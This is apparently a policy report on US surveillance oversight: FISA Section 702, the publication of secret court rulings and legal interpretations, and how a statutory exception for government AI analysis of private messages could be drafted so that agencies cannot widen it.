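Testing has to include enough cases to catch rare mistakes. An assistant that breaks a rule in 1% of its answers would commit 100 violations a day if it gave 10,000 answers. A reviewer who checks 50 random answers would have about a 61% chance of finding no violations (0.99^50). With 300 answers, that chance falls to about 5%. The reviewer would also have to repeat the test after each major update, because a new version may make different mistakes. Under a yearly approval like the FISA Court's, the system could change several times before the next approval.

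### The reviewers inside the agencies

US security agencies mostly rely on their own staff to check whether exceptions are held to their terms. Biden's 2024 framework told them to set up governance boards and keep lists of high-impact uses. Board members, chief AI officers and the Pentagon's weapons reviewers have clearances, can examine a system before anyone uses it, and can question the engineers directly. An outside reviewer might spend months getting the same access.

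Internal reviewers answer to the person who wants the system to work. A chief AI officer can waive the safeguards the officer is supposed to enforce, and a board of the agency's own managers will rarely include anyone whose job is to object. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office by about half, to 46 people. That office still reports to Congress, but it has fewer people to test a growing number of AI systems.

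### Does outside review slow agencies down?

Officials argue that outside review takes time they may not have, and that internal lawyers already stop many bad ideas before an outsider could hear of them. The second claim is hard to check because the public doesn't learn of plans that lawyers quietly reject. But internal lawyers made the 2004 changes to the President's Surveillance Program and shut down the FBI's filter tool in 2025, and outsiders had found neither problem.

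The same cases show the limits of relying on internal lawyers. Both corrections came months or years after the problem began, the first only after a threat of mass resignation. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently later accepted a similar filter. Internal lawyers seem to work best when someone outside may later check their advice.

Reviewing every individual use can cause delays, but lawmakers have found ways around them. FISA lets the Attorney General approve emergency surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day would overwhelm any court or board that tried to approve each one. A reviewer could instead approve the system before its first use and then check samples from its logs, which would not slow analysts down. The FISA Court already reviews Section 702 in roughly this way, through general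 rules and reports of violations, and the greatest weakness of that review has been searches that nobody recorded.

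## Do reporting and publication duties work?

Reporting duties have worked better for numbers than for legal interpretations. Since 2014 the US intelligence agencies have published yearly statistics, which have informed the debate over FBI searches. A 2015 law requires the government to review significant FISA Court rulings for release, and officials had published several by 2025. But officials kept the March 2026 ruling on search filters secret while Congress debated renewing Section 702. They also missed the September deadline for releasing it, and nobody had the power to make them publish it in time.

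### What each duty could have revealed

Lawmakers can require agencies to publish statistics, to report to legislators in secret, or to publish the legal interpretations they rely on. Each duty would have exposed different parts of the American programmes.

| Programme | Statistics | Secret reports to legislators | Published interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar Wind | Little: it ran outside FISA, so FISA counts missed it | Some: officials briefed a few members | The claim that FISA did not bind the president |
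| Bulk phone records | Little: a handful of orders covered nearly everyone | Much, but mainly to the committees | The reading of "relevant" |
| FBI searches for Americans | Much: millions of search terms | Much, including rule violations | The rules that allowed the searches |
| Filter tools | Nothing: nobody recorded the searches | The March 2026 ruling | What counts as a query |

The phone records programme shows how statistics can mislead. The government told Congress that the FISA Court had approved 212 applications for business records in 2012. That number is small, but a few of those orders covered the calls of most of the country.

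Secret reports informed some members of Congress about the programme. On 26 May 2011, the day Congress renewed Section 215 for four years, Senator Ron Wyden warned that many members had "no idea how the law is being secretly interpreted", and Senator Mark Udall predicted that Americans would be "stunned" to find out (Privacy SOS, *What's secret stays secret*). In a 2012 letter, the two senators wrote that they had at first accepted the government's claims about the programme's value but had grown sceptical (Common Dreams (2012)). They could not tell voters what the programme was, so few people outside Congress understood the warning until the Snowden leaks.

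### The yearly statistics

ODNI began publishing surveillance statistics voluntarily in 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act made publication compulsory in 2015, according to Georgetown Law's *Official Reports and Judicial Correspondence*. The law requires counts of FISA orders and their targets, searches for Americans in Section 702 data, national security letters, and criminal cases in which prosecutors gave notice that they would use FISA evidence. Prosecutors gave this notice in six cases in 2025, up from two in 2024.

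Congress at first exempted the FBI from the search counts. In 2018, it accepted the bureau's refusal to count its searches. In *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*, published by his Senate office in 2019, Senator Wyden pointed out that a newly released FISA Court ruling showed the FBI could count them. The 2024 law removed the exemption, although the FBI was already publishing totals by then.

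Published numbers often need explaining. When the NSA shares a report that mentions an American, it usually hides the name, but another agency can ask for it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, readers might think agencies had become far more interested in Americans in general.

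The statistics also cannot show whether the law's meaning has changed. In 2025 the government obtained business records involving 268,369 identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, more than four times as many as in 2024. One unusually large request or a broader reading of the law could explain the increase.

The biggest gap in the reporting is the number of Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally under Section 702. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, does not require this figure. In the earlier example of an engineer in Istanbul with a cousin in Ohio, the engineer is counted as a target, but the cousin appears in no total unless somebody searches for the cousin. The statute also requires no figures for surveillance under Executive Order 12333 or for data that agencies buy.

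Intelligence officials have argued that they cannot produce a reliable estimate of incidental collection without intruding further on privacy. Analysts would have to read messages that would otherwise have gone unread, identify the people in them, and find out whether they were Americans. But a random sample would limit the intrusion, and the NSA used one in 2011, when it examined about 50,000 internet transactions to estimate how many purely domestic messages it was collecting. For that study, it mostly had to establish where people were, which is easier than establishing their nationality. Congress could still learn from a rough estimate, with a stated margin of error, whether the number is in the thousands or the millions.

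### The 2015 publication rule

Before 2015, senators who wanted the FISA Court's legal reasoning made public could only ask. Four of them, including Wyden and Udall, wrote to ask the court for summaries of its opinions, according to FAS's *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions*.

The USA FREEDOM Act replaced such requests with a duty to review and publish. The Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, must review every FISA Court ruling that contains a "significant construction or interpretation" of law and publish as much of it as practicable. Officials can black out sensitive passages. If they think even a redacted version would be too dangerous, they can waive publication, but the Attorney General must then write a public summary of the legal interpretation. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day deadline for the review.

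The rule covers only court rulings. John Yoo wrote his 2001 opinion on FISA as an executive branch lawyer, so it would have stayed secret under the rule.

| Ruling | What it showed | Time until release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | The court rejected the FBI's search rules | About a year |
| April 2022 | More than 278,000 improper FBI searches | About 13 months |
| February 2025 | The court rejected rules for drug trafficking surveillance | 180 days |
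| March 2025 | The court renewed the programme and described a filter tool | 178 days |
| March 2026 | Objections to filter tools, according to press reports | Still secret after more than 260 days |

The deadline seems to have helped at first, since officials released both 2025 rulings just before it passed. The 2022 ruling shows how useful publication can be. It came out in May 2023, seven months before Section 702 was due to expire. The advocacy group Demand Progress immediately argued that the abuses described in the ruling put the renewal at risk, and Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches when it renewed Section 702 in 2024.

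### The test of 2026

The secret reporting duty worked in 2026. The Justice Department must send significant FISA Court rulings to the intelligence and judiciary committees within 45 days, and in April it delivered the 17 March ruling. Wyden wrote to colleagues on 13 April that many members of Congress were still "in the dark" about the ruling.

On 30 April the Senate was considering a short extension of Section 702. Wyden wanted a shorter one, but agreed to 45 days after the leaders of the Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, promised to ask for the ruling's release. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) said the deal would guarantee declassification. But the senators had no power to order publication, and in the letter to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General they wrote only that they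 "expect" it within 15 days, which would have been before the next vote.

The date they set, 15 May, passed without a release. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told colleagues that a classified letter describing the court's findings was available in the Senate's secure reading room. Every senator could then read the main points but could not discuss them with voters. Wyden's Senate office says he then proposed a five-week extension with a transparency condition, and Republicans blocked it. The ruling was still secret when Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

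The 180-day deadline for declassifying the FISA Court opinion passed on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported almost two weeks later that the government had still not released the text.

In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche. They called the delay illegal and asked Clayton and Blanche to explain it and name the officials responsible for it by 6 November. *Senators* notes that the government's public documentation promises a review "within 180 days of issuance".

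The statute counts the 180 days from the start of the review but does not say when the review must start, so an official could argue that the period began after 17 March. However, the April letter from Cotton and Warner described the review as already under way. If it was, the deadline fell no later than 27 October.

Neither Clayton nor Blanche had answered publicly by early December. The Justice Department might say it wanted to wait for its appeal, which the press had reported, but the statute makes no exception for rulings under appeal. The government also does not appear to have issued the public summary that a waiver requires. EPIC asked ODNI for the ruling in October under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and sued on 24 November because it had received no response.

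### Why nobody could enforce the deadline

The publication rule sets no penalty for missing the deadline and gives no one a right to sue over it. The officials who must publish rulings also decide which ones are significant and what to black out, so a dispute over a missing text goes to the people withholding it.

Outsiders have had little success in court. The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the FISA Court's opinions. The FISA Court's appeals court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021 (ACLU). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act instead and lost in March 2019. The ruling weakened the 2015 rule, according to *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions* (Mackey, 2019). EPIC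 can point to a clearer deadline, but the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a renewal debate.

Congress has stronger tools but rarely uses them. Under its own rules, the Senate can vote to publish classified information over a president's objection, but it appears never to have done so. Congress could also refuse to renew Section 702 until it saw the ruling the government was withholding. But when the law lapsed in June, collection continued under that ruling, so the lapse put little pressure on officials to release it.

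Congress also has trouble enforcing requirements for secret reports. Grassley and Durbin (2025) objected to Justice Department rules on attending FISA Court proceedings, which the 2024 law entitles certain members of Congress to attend. In July 2026 House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the intelligence agencies had broken several reporting laws, including one that requires a report on foreign threats to a federal election at least 180 days before it. The Democrats were in the minority and had political reasons to complain, but a missing report is easy to verify.

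### The case against secret law

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues for publication in a 2016 report, *The New Era of Secret Law*. She distinguishes secret facts, such as the name of a target, from secret rules. In her view, a democracy can tolerate many secret facts, but people who don't know the rules cannot obey them, challenge them in court or vote to change them. Secret rules also tend to be worse, because lawyers who expect no outside readers have less reason to address the strongest objections. Yoo, for example, failed to mention FISA's wartime exception.

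Goitein found that at least 74 opinions, memos and letters on national security that the OLC issued between 2002 and 2009 were still classified. She proposed that officials from several agencies, not just the one that wants secrecy, decide whether to withhold a legal interpretation, and that no interpretation stay secret indefinitely.

The government replies that publishing a legal interpretation can expose a surveillance method. If officials had announced in 2006 that "relevant" covered everyone's phone records, they would have revealed the programme, and a terrorist could then have avoided phones.

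Rulings that the government has already released allow a partial test of this reply. In April 2013 the Obama administration told a judge that releasing the FISA Court's 2011 ruling on domestic messages could cause "exceptionally grave and serious damage to the national security" (Kravets (2013), in *Surveillance Court’s Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say*). That August the administration released the ruling with parts blacked out, and the surveillance described in it continued for years. The test isn't entirely fair, because Snowden had revealed much about the programme between April and August. But the ruling's legal reasoning could evidently be separated from its most sensitive details.

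The 2025 releases are better evidence because no leak forced them. When ODNI published the March 2025 ruling, it said the blacked-out passages mostly described particular targets, techniques and technology, and it treated the legal analysis as unclassified. That ruling discussed the FBI's filter tool. The March 2026 ruling reportedly concerns the same kind of technology, so the subject alone cannot explain withholding its whole text.

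The reply is strongest when the legal question depends on a secret fact. Officials published the rulings on which companies must help with Section 702 surveillance but redacted the type of company, so publication did not produce an informed debate. The phone records programme is also a hard case for Goitein's side, though it produced few results, which suggests that exposing it would have done little harm. These cases support redacting facts, or publishing a summary when redaction is not enough, but not keeping an entire ruling secret.

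### Lists of government AI

Civilian agencies in the United States publish yearly inventories of the AI systems they use. President Trump ordered the first ones in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The inventories published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. Entries describe a tool's purpose and stage of development, and those for riskier tools also cover safeguards such as testing.

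In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found gaps or errors in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it checked. Agencies can also list systems late. The Department of Homeland Security did not list the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify until seven months after a leak revealed it.

Public inventories of government AI use mostly leave out security agencies. The White House budget office does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to publish inventories, and other agencies can omit AI in national security systems. The public lists would show that an agency uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, but not whether the NSA uses one to search Americans' messages.

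Biden's 2024 framework required security agencies to compile classified inventories of their high-impact AI uses every year and report them to the president's national security adviser, but agencies did not have to send them to Congress. It is not publicly known whether agencies have kept compiling these inventories since the Trump administration reviewed Biden's AI policies. In 2021, Pentagon officials counted 685 AI projects for Congress, but that inventory left out classified ones.

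The intelligence committees can ask for such a list, and the law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities in general. But they would not learn from a list of tools how government lawyers interpret the rules for using each one. An entry could accurately describe an AI assistant as a tool that "searches foreign intelligence reports" even if the lawyers had decided that its searches for Americans did not count as queries. The public would not learn of that decision through the 2015 publication rule unless the FISA Court ruled on it.

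## How could an exception for government AI use be drafted to stay bounded?

Careful drafting can block most of the ways surveillance exceptions have widened, if officials obey the text or somebody finds out when they do not. The most useful techniques are to list the permitted purposes, define the restricted act by its effect, keep the same limits on data wherever it goes, and let people outside the government enforce the rules. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill introduced in Congress in March 2026, uses most of these techniques but has not passed. The Senate's draft defence bill would put some limits on military AI into law, but Congress does not appear to have enacted a final version by 6 December.

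### Closing the gaps that agencies used

Several exceptions widened through an open-ended word such as "relevant". A closed list instead forbids anything it does not name. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would let officials read an American's messages found by searching Section 702 data in only four cases: a judge has approved surveillance of that person, someone's life is in imminent danger, the person consents, or the purpose is defence against cyberattacks.

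The bill would apply the same rule to a search whatever its purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argues that the 2024 ban on purely criminal searches had little effect, because agents can usually say a search also serves foreign intelligence.

A rule that defines an activity by its effect covers any tool that has that effect. The FBI did not count the use of its filter tool as a query, but the bill would define a query as any use of "1 or more terms" to retrieve Section 702 information, by hand or automatically, including from a subset already retrieved. Its limits would also cover searches that name nobody if a significant purpose is to find information about Americans or people in the United States. A request for a list of people in Ohio who might be helping a foreign government would therefore be covered. The definition may still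 miss an AI system that automatically reads every new message and raises alerts, because lawyers could argue that such a system uses no search terms.

Limits on data can also continue to apply when the data moves to another agency or use, as the EU Court required in 2022 for data retained for national security. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Sen. Mike Lee, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would extend the limits on using Section 702 material in criminal cases to civil and administrative ones. Agencies would generally have to delete messages they had not reviewed within five years of collecting them. Federal agencies also could not obtain records from state or local police that federal law would have barred them from collecting in the same way.

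Some prohibitions should have no waiver. The 2024 ban on "about" collection has none, and PCLOB staff reported in 2026 that the collection had not resumed. This is only weak evidence that such bans hold, since the NSA had already stopped the practice in 2017.

An exclusive-authority clause makes a statute the only legal basis for an activity. FISA's clause covers only surveillance as the act defines it. The bill would add a similar clause for location data about people in the United States. It would also apply its search rules to messages that agencies collect outside FISA, so that agencies could not avoid the rules by searching a different database.

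Congress can also refuse to pay for an activity. In September 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. But the same law let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and parts of the project moved to the NSA. Like any other rule, a funding ban can therefore fail because of its own exception. Bans in annual spending bills also usually lapse unless Congress renews them.

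Automatic logs make the other limits easier to check. The bill would require a record of every search and every time an official reads protected results. The record of an automated search would have to name the official who caused it, so an agency could not attribute the search to the software alone.

Finally, a law can give people outside the government a remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with contacts abroad, could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so soon. The bill would let people sue if they had a reasonable basis to believe that surveillance had violated their rights. If the government claimed that the case would expose state secrets, a judge could examine the evidence in private. The bill would also bar courts from admitting evidence that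 officials had obtained by reading messages in violation of the search rules.

### A worked exception

Suppose a law bars federal agencies from using AI to analyse stored private messages, and Congress wants to make an exception for the NSA. The exception could read as follows:

1. The NSA may use AI to analyse messages collected under Section 702, but only to find plans for a terrorist attack, spying by a foreign government, or cyberattacks from abroad.
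2. Any step by a person or a machine that singles out an American, or anyone in the United States, is a search for that person. It does not matter what the step is called or whether anyone typed a name.
3. A search may show only that a match exists and which foreign target it involves. Nobody may read the messages, or anything the AI infers from them, without a court order based on probable cause, the person's consent, or an immediate threat to life.
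4. These limits apply to the messages, and to anything the AI derives from them, wherever they go. Other agencies may receive only finished reports on the purposes in clause 1. Nobody may use the material in any other criminal, civil or immigration case.
5. The NSA may not combine the messages with other data, including data it has bought, unless this section names the dataset.
6. The system must log each search, the person responsible, the messages opened and the version of the AI model. A search without a log is unlawful.
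7. No other law, order or claim of presidential power permits this analysis, and no official may waive these limits. Nobody may act on a legal interpretation of this section until Congress's intelligence committees have received it.
8. The NSA may not spend money on analysis that this section forbids. Courts must exclude evidence obtained through such analysis, and anyone with good reason to believe that they were searched unlawfully may sue.
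9. This permission ends after four years, even if a court has approved surveillance for longer.

### Six attempts to widen it

An agency could first try to stretch a key term. If an analyst opens the messages of the engineer in Istanbul and clicks on the name of his cousin in Ohio, clause 2 counts the click as a search because it singles out the cousin. The NSA's lawyers might then approve an AI summary of everyone the engineer writes to, arguing that a summary of forty people singles out none of them. If the summary gives each person a paragraph, a judge should reject that argument. A single sentence about the cousin in a long report is harder to classify, so some information about Americans would probably get past the clause.

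The purposes in clause 1 can also be stretched. An FBI agent justified searching for 19,000 donors by citing foreign influence on a congressional campaign, and a lawyer could describe such influence as spying. Clause 3 would protect the donors better than clause 1, because a judge would have to find probable cause before anyone could read a particular donor's messages.

The second threat is a secret legal opinion that the limits do not bind the president. Clause 7 rules out John Yoo's argument that Congress had not clearly bound the president, but not Bush's later claim that his powers as commander-in-chief overrode any conflicting law. Bush bypassed FISA despite its exclusive-authority clause.

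The duty to send new interpretations to the committees would stop a lawyer who obeys it from keeping one secret, and a lawyer who hid an opinion would be breaking the law. The funding ban also gives budget officials a reason to refuse money. But nothing in the text would reveal an opinion that officials are determined to hide. Secret interpretations were still a concern in April 2026, when Representative Thomas Massie wrote that he had read a classified letter from Senator Wyden about a "secret government interpretation of FISA law", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

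Officials might also reuse the data to pursue other crimes. Suppose the AI is looking for foreign spies and finds an email in which the cousin admits to tax fraud. Clause 4 bars prosecutors from using the email, and clause 8 requires a court to exclude it. However, an official could quietly suggest that tax inspectors audit the cousin, and the inspectors could find the fraud on their own. The cousin would never learn about the email and so could not ask a judge to exclude any evidence.

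The Government Surveillance Reform Act includes a partial safeguard that the worked exception lacks. Prosecutors must already tell defendants when they use evidence derived from FISA surveillance. The bill would extend that duty to any evidence the government would not originally have had without the surveillance, even if investigators later obtained it another way. An official could still evade the requirement by concealing the surveillance tip.

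A new dataset is easier to keep out. If the NSA bought a month of phone locations and wanted to match them to the messages, clause 5 would forbid it until Congress added the dataset by name. But the AI model's supplier might have trained it on bought personal data, which would influence the analysis without anyone visibly combining files. The collection of messages can also grow. When the FISA Court approved drug trafficking as a subject in 2025, the NSA gained new foreign targets and new messages. Clause 1 would stop the AI from looking for drug traffickers, but the AI could still read the new messages in search of spies.

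Another agency might also want access. Under clause 4, the FBI would receive finished reports on the listed purposes but could not search the messages. It could instead ask an NSA analyst to run a search, or send one of its agents to work at the NSA and run it there. Either search would still have to serve a listed purpose and meet clause 3. The log would show who ran the search but not necessarily who requested it, so the drafters should require that in clause 6.

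The draft is weakest against routine renewal. Clause 9 removes the kind of transition period that has kept Section 702 collection going since June 2026, so the permission would end as soon as it expired. But Congress could extend it with one line in a defence bill. The drafters could require a separate vote, but no Congress can bind a later one, so the same line could cancel that requirement. The record on sunset clauses shows that an end date helps mostly when the public knows what is up for renewal.

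### The surveillance bills of 2026

Ron Wyden and Mike Lee introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in the Senate, and Zoe Lofgren and Warren Davidson led it in the House. In *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026), Lofgren's office called it the only reform bill with sponsors from both parties in both chambers. The bill would set rules for searches, ban federal police agencies from buying most personal data about Americans from brokers, and repeal the 2024 change that widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance.

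It is broader and looser than the worked exception. It covers every federal agency with Section 702 data and much surveillance outside FISA, but it does not narrow the list of foreign intelligence purposes. It also lets the Attorney General delay any provision for up to a year if agencies need time to build systems or train staff. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies could still voluntarily hand over customer data, except location data, without a warrant.

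Competing proposals range from a second reform bill to simple extensions. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4082* (2026) lists several, and Adam Klein, a former chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, described another to senators in January 2026 (Klein (2026), in *Review and Reform*).

| Proposal | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Court order to read Americans' messages; Section 702 extended to April 2030 | Not enacted; sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 March |
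| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act (H.R. 7816) | Reform of searches, with a ban on buying data from brokers | Not enacted |
| H.R. 8512 | Extension to April 2029 | Not enacted |
| S. 4344 | Extension for three years | Not enacted |
| FISA Accountability and Extension Act | Extension for eight years; easier access for Congress to FISA Court proceedings | Not enacted |

BillTrack50's record (2026), which dates from May, lists the committee referral as the last action. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Sledge reports that two Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, support renewing Section 702 before then.

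### Military AI in the defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June to approve its version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

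A provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the defense bill would turn the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons from a directive into a law, so that only Congress could change the rules. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the provision would in effect override Trump's order by keeping people involved in decisions to kill.

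The directive does not clearly define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Senate text would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon have a fail-safe for manual control and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. Because these requirements depend on how a weapon works, giving a new type of weapon a different name would not exempt it.

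The text would also prohibit, without exception, using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out. An AI system could therefore recommend the targets and a person could approve the launch without violating the prohibition, even if that person had little time to question the advice. A definition based on effect would have to cover recommendations that an official could not realistically check.

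The text is weaker on domestic surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, its protections there are less specific than those in rival proposals by other Democratic senators. Because the Pentagon's contracts allow "any lawful use," vague wording in the statute would give the department more discretion.

The law would also need someone to check compliance. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that weapons work against realistic opponents, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

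The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House and Senate have to agree on one text. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate's sometimes more rigid. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging Congress in late October to include strong limits.

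### The case against tight drafting

Closed lists go out of date quickly, and the one in the worked exception already has. Clause 1 leaves out foreign missile tests and drug trafficking, both of which the NSA may look for today. Omitting missile tests is a drafting mistake that could easily be fixed by applying the list only to material about Americans. New threats are a harder problem, because an agency would have to wait for Congress to add them. Lawmakers can move fairly fast, but even the fourteen months France took to restore struck-down scanning powers is a long time in a crisis. The example therefore only partly answers this objection. Its definition of a search should last longer than its list, because the definition does not mention any particular tool.

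Klein argues that rivals face no such limits. Russian security services, for instance, have direct access to their country's phone and internet traffic. He also notes that democracies collect on a large scale. In 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service was reportedly copying 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at one exchange in Frankfurt. These points are a good argument against ending Section 702, but a weaker one against clauses 2 and 3, which leave the NSA free to read the messages of foreigners abroad. Clauses 1 and 5 do restrict analysis of foreigners, and an agency that cannot combine datasets would sometimes miss a connection that a rival would find.

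Klein's strongest objection is that a court order comes too late, because agents run searches early, when they know little about a person and cannot show probable cause. He cites the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas. The FBI had emails between the gunman, Major Nidal Hasan, and the extremist cleric Anwar al-Awlaki, but investigators failed to search the database for all of them. Awlaki was an American citizen, so he could not have been a Section 702 target, but the lesson about searching stored messages still applies. Klein also describes a recent case in which a search for an American revealed contact with a foreign terrorist group. The person had already chosen targets in the United States, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks.

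Under clause 3, an agent in either case would have learned at once that the suspect was in contact with a foreign target. The agent could then have read the messages only with an order or if there was an immediate threat to life. That would have been enough if other evidence was strong. If the messages were the only evidence, the agent might have had to wait, a problem clause 3 does not solve.

The extra work looks manageable but substantial. The FBI used 7,413 search terms linked to Americans in 2025, and about 28% of its searches returned any data. If agents needed an order only to read results, they would file roughly 2,100 applications a year (7,413 × 0.28). The FISA Court received 1,752 applications of all kinds in 2016, so its workload could more than double from that level. Agents wouldn't need an order in some cases where the person consented, such as warnings to hacking victims,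 but unrecorded filter searches would add other cases.

Opponents of new limits also say that the 2024 reforms are working, and Klein wants Congress to give them time before making deeper changes. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general attributes most of the remaining improper searches to administrative errors such as typos. The inspector general also found signs of excessive caution, with some FBI staff saying that "audit fatigue" made colleagues reluctant to search the data at all.

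Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* replies that a court order would reduce that fear, because a weak application would only be refused, whereas an agent who runs an improper search today can face discipline. That seems plausible for agents with a strong case, but others might not bother to apply. The worked exception's logs and lawsuits would also give agents new reasons to worry, which could make the problem worse. Protecting agents who promptly report an honest mistake would help, but the exception does not do this.

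The last objection is that judges defer to the government on security whatever the text says. The judge in the Hasbajrami case, for example, admitted evidence from searches made without a required warrant. Clause 8 would have required the judge to exclude it. Judges would still decide what "singles out" and "spying" mean, and they might accept the government's reading. They have enforced specific rules more firmly than words such as "relevant", but specific wording helps only in cases that reach a court.
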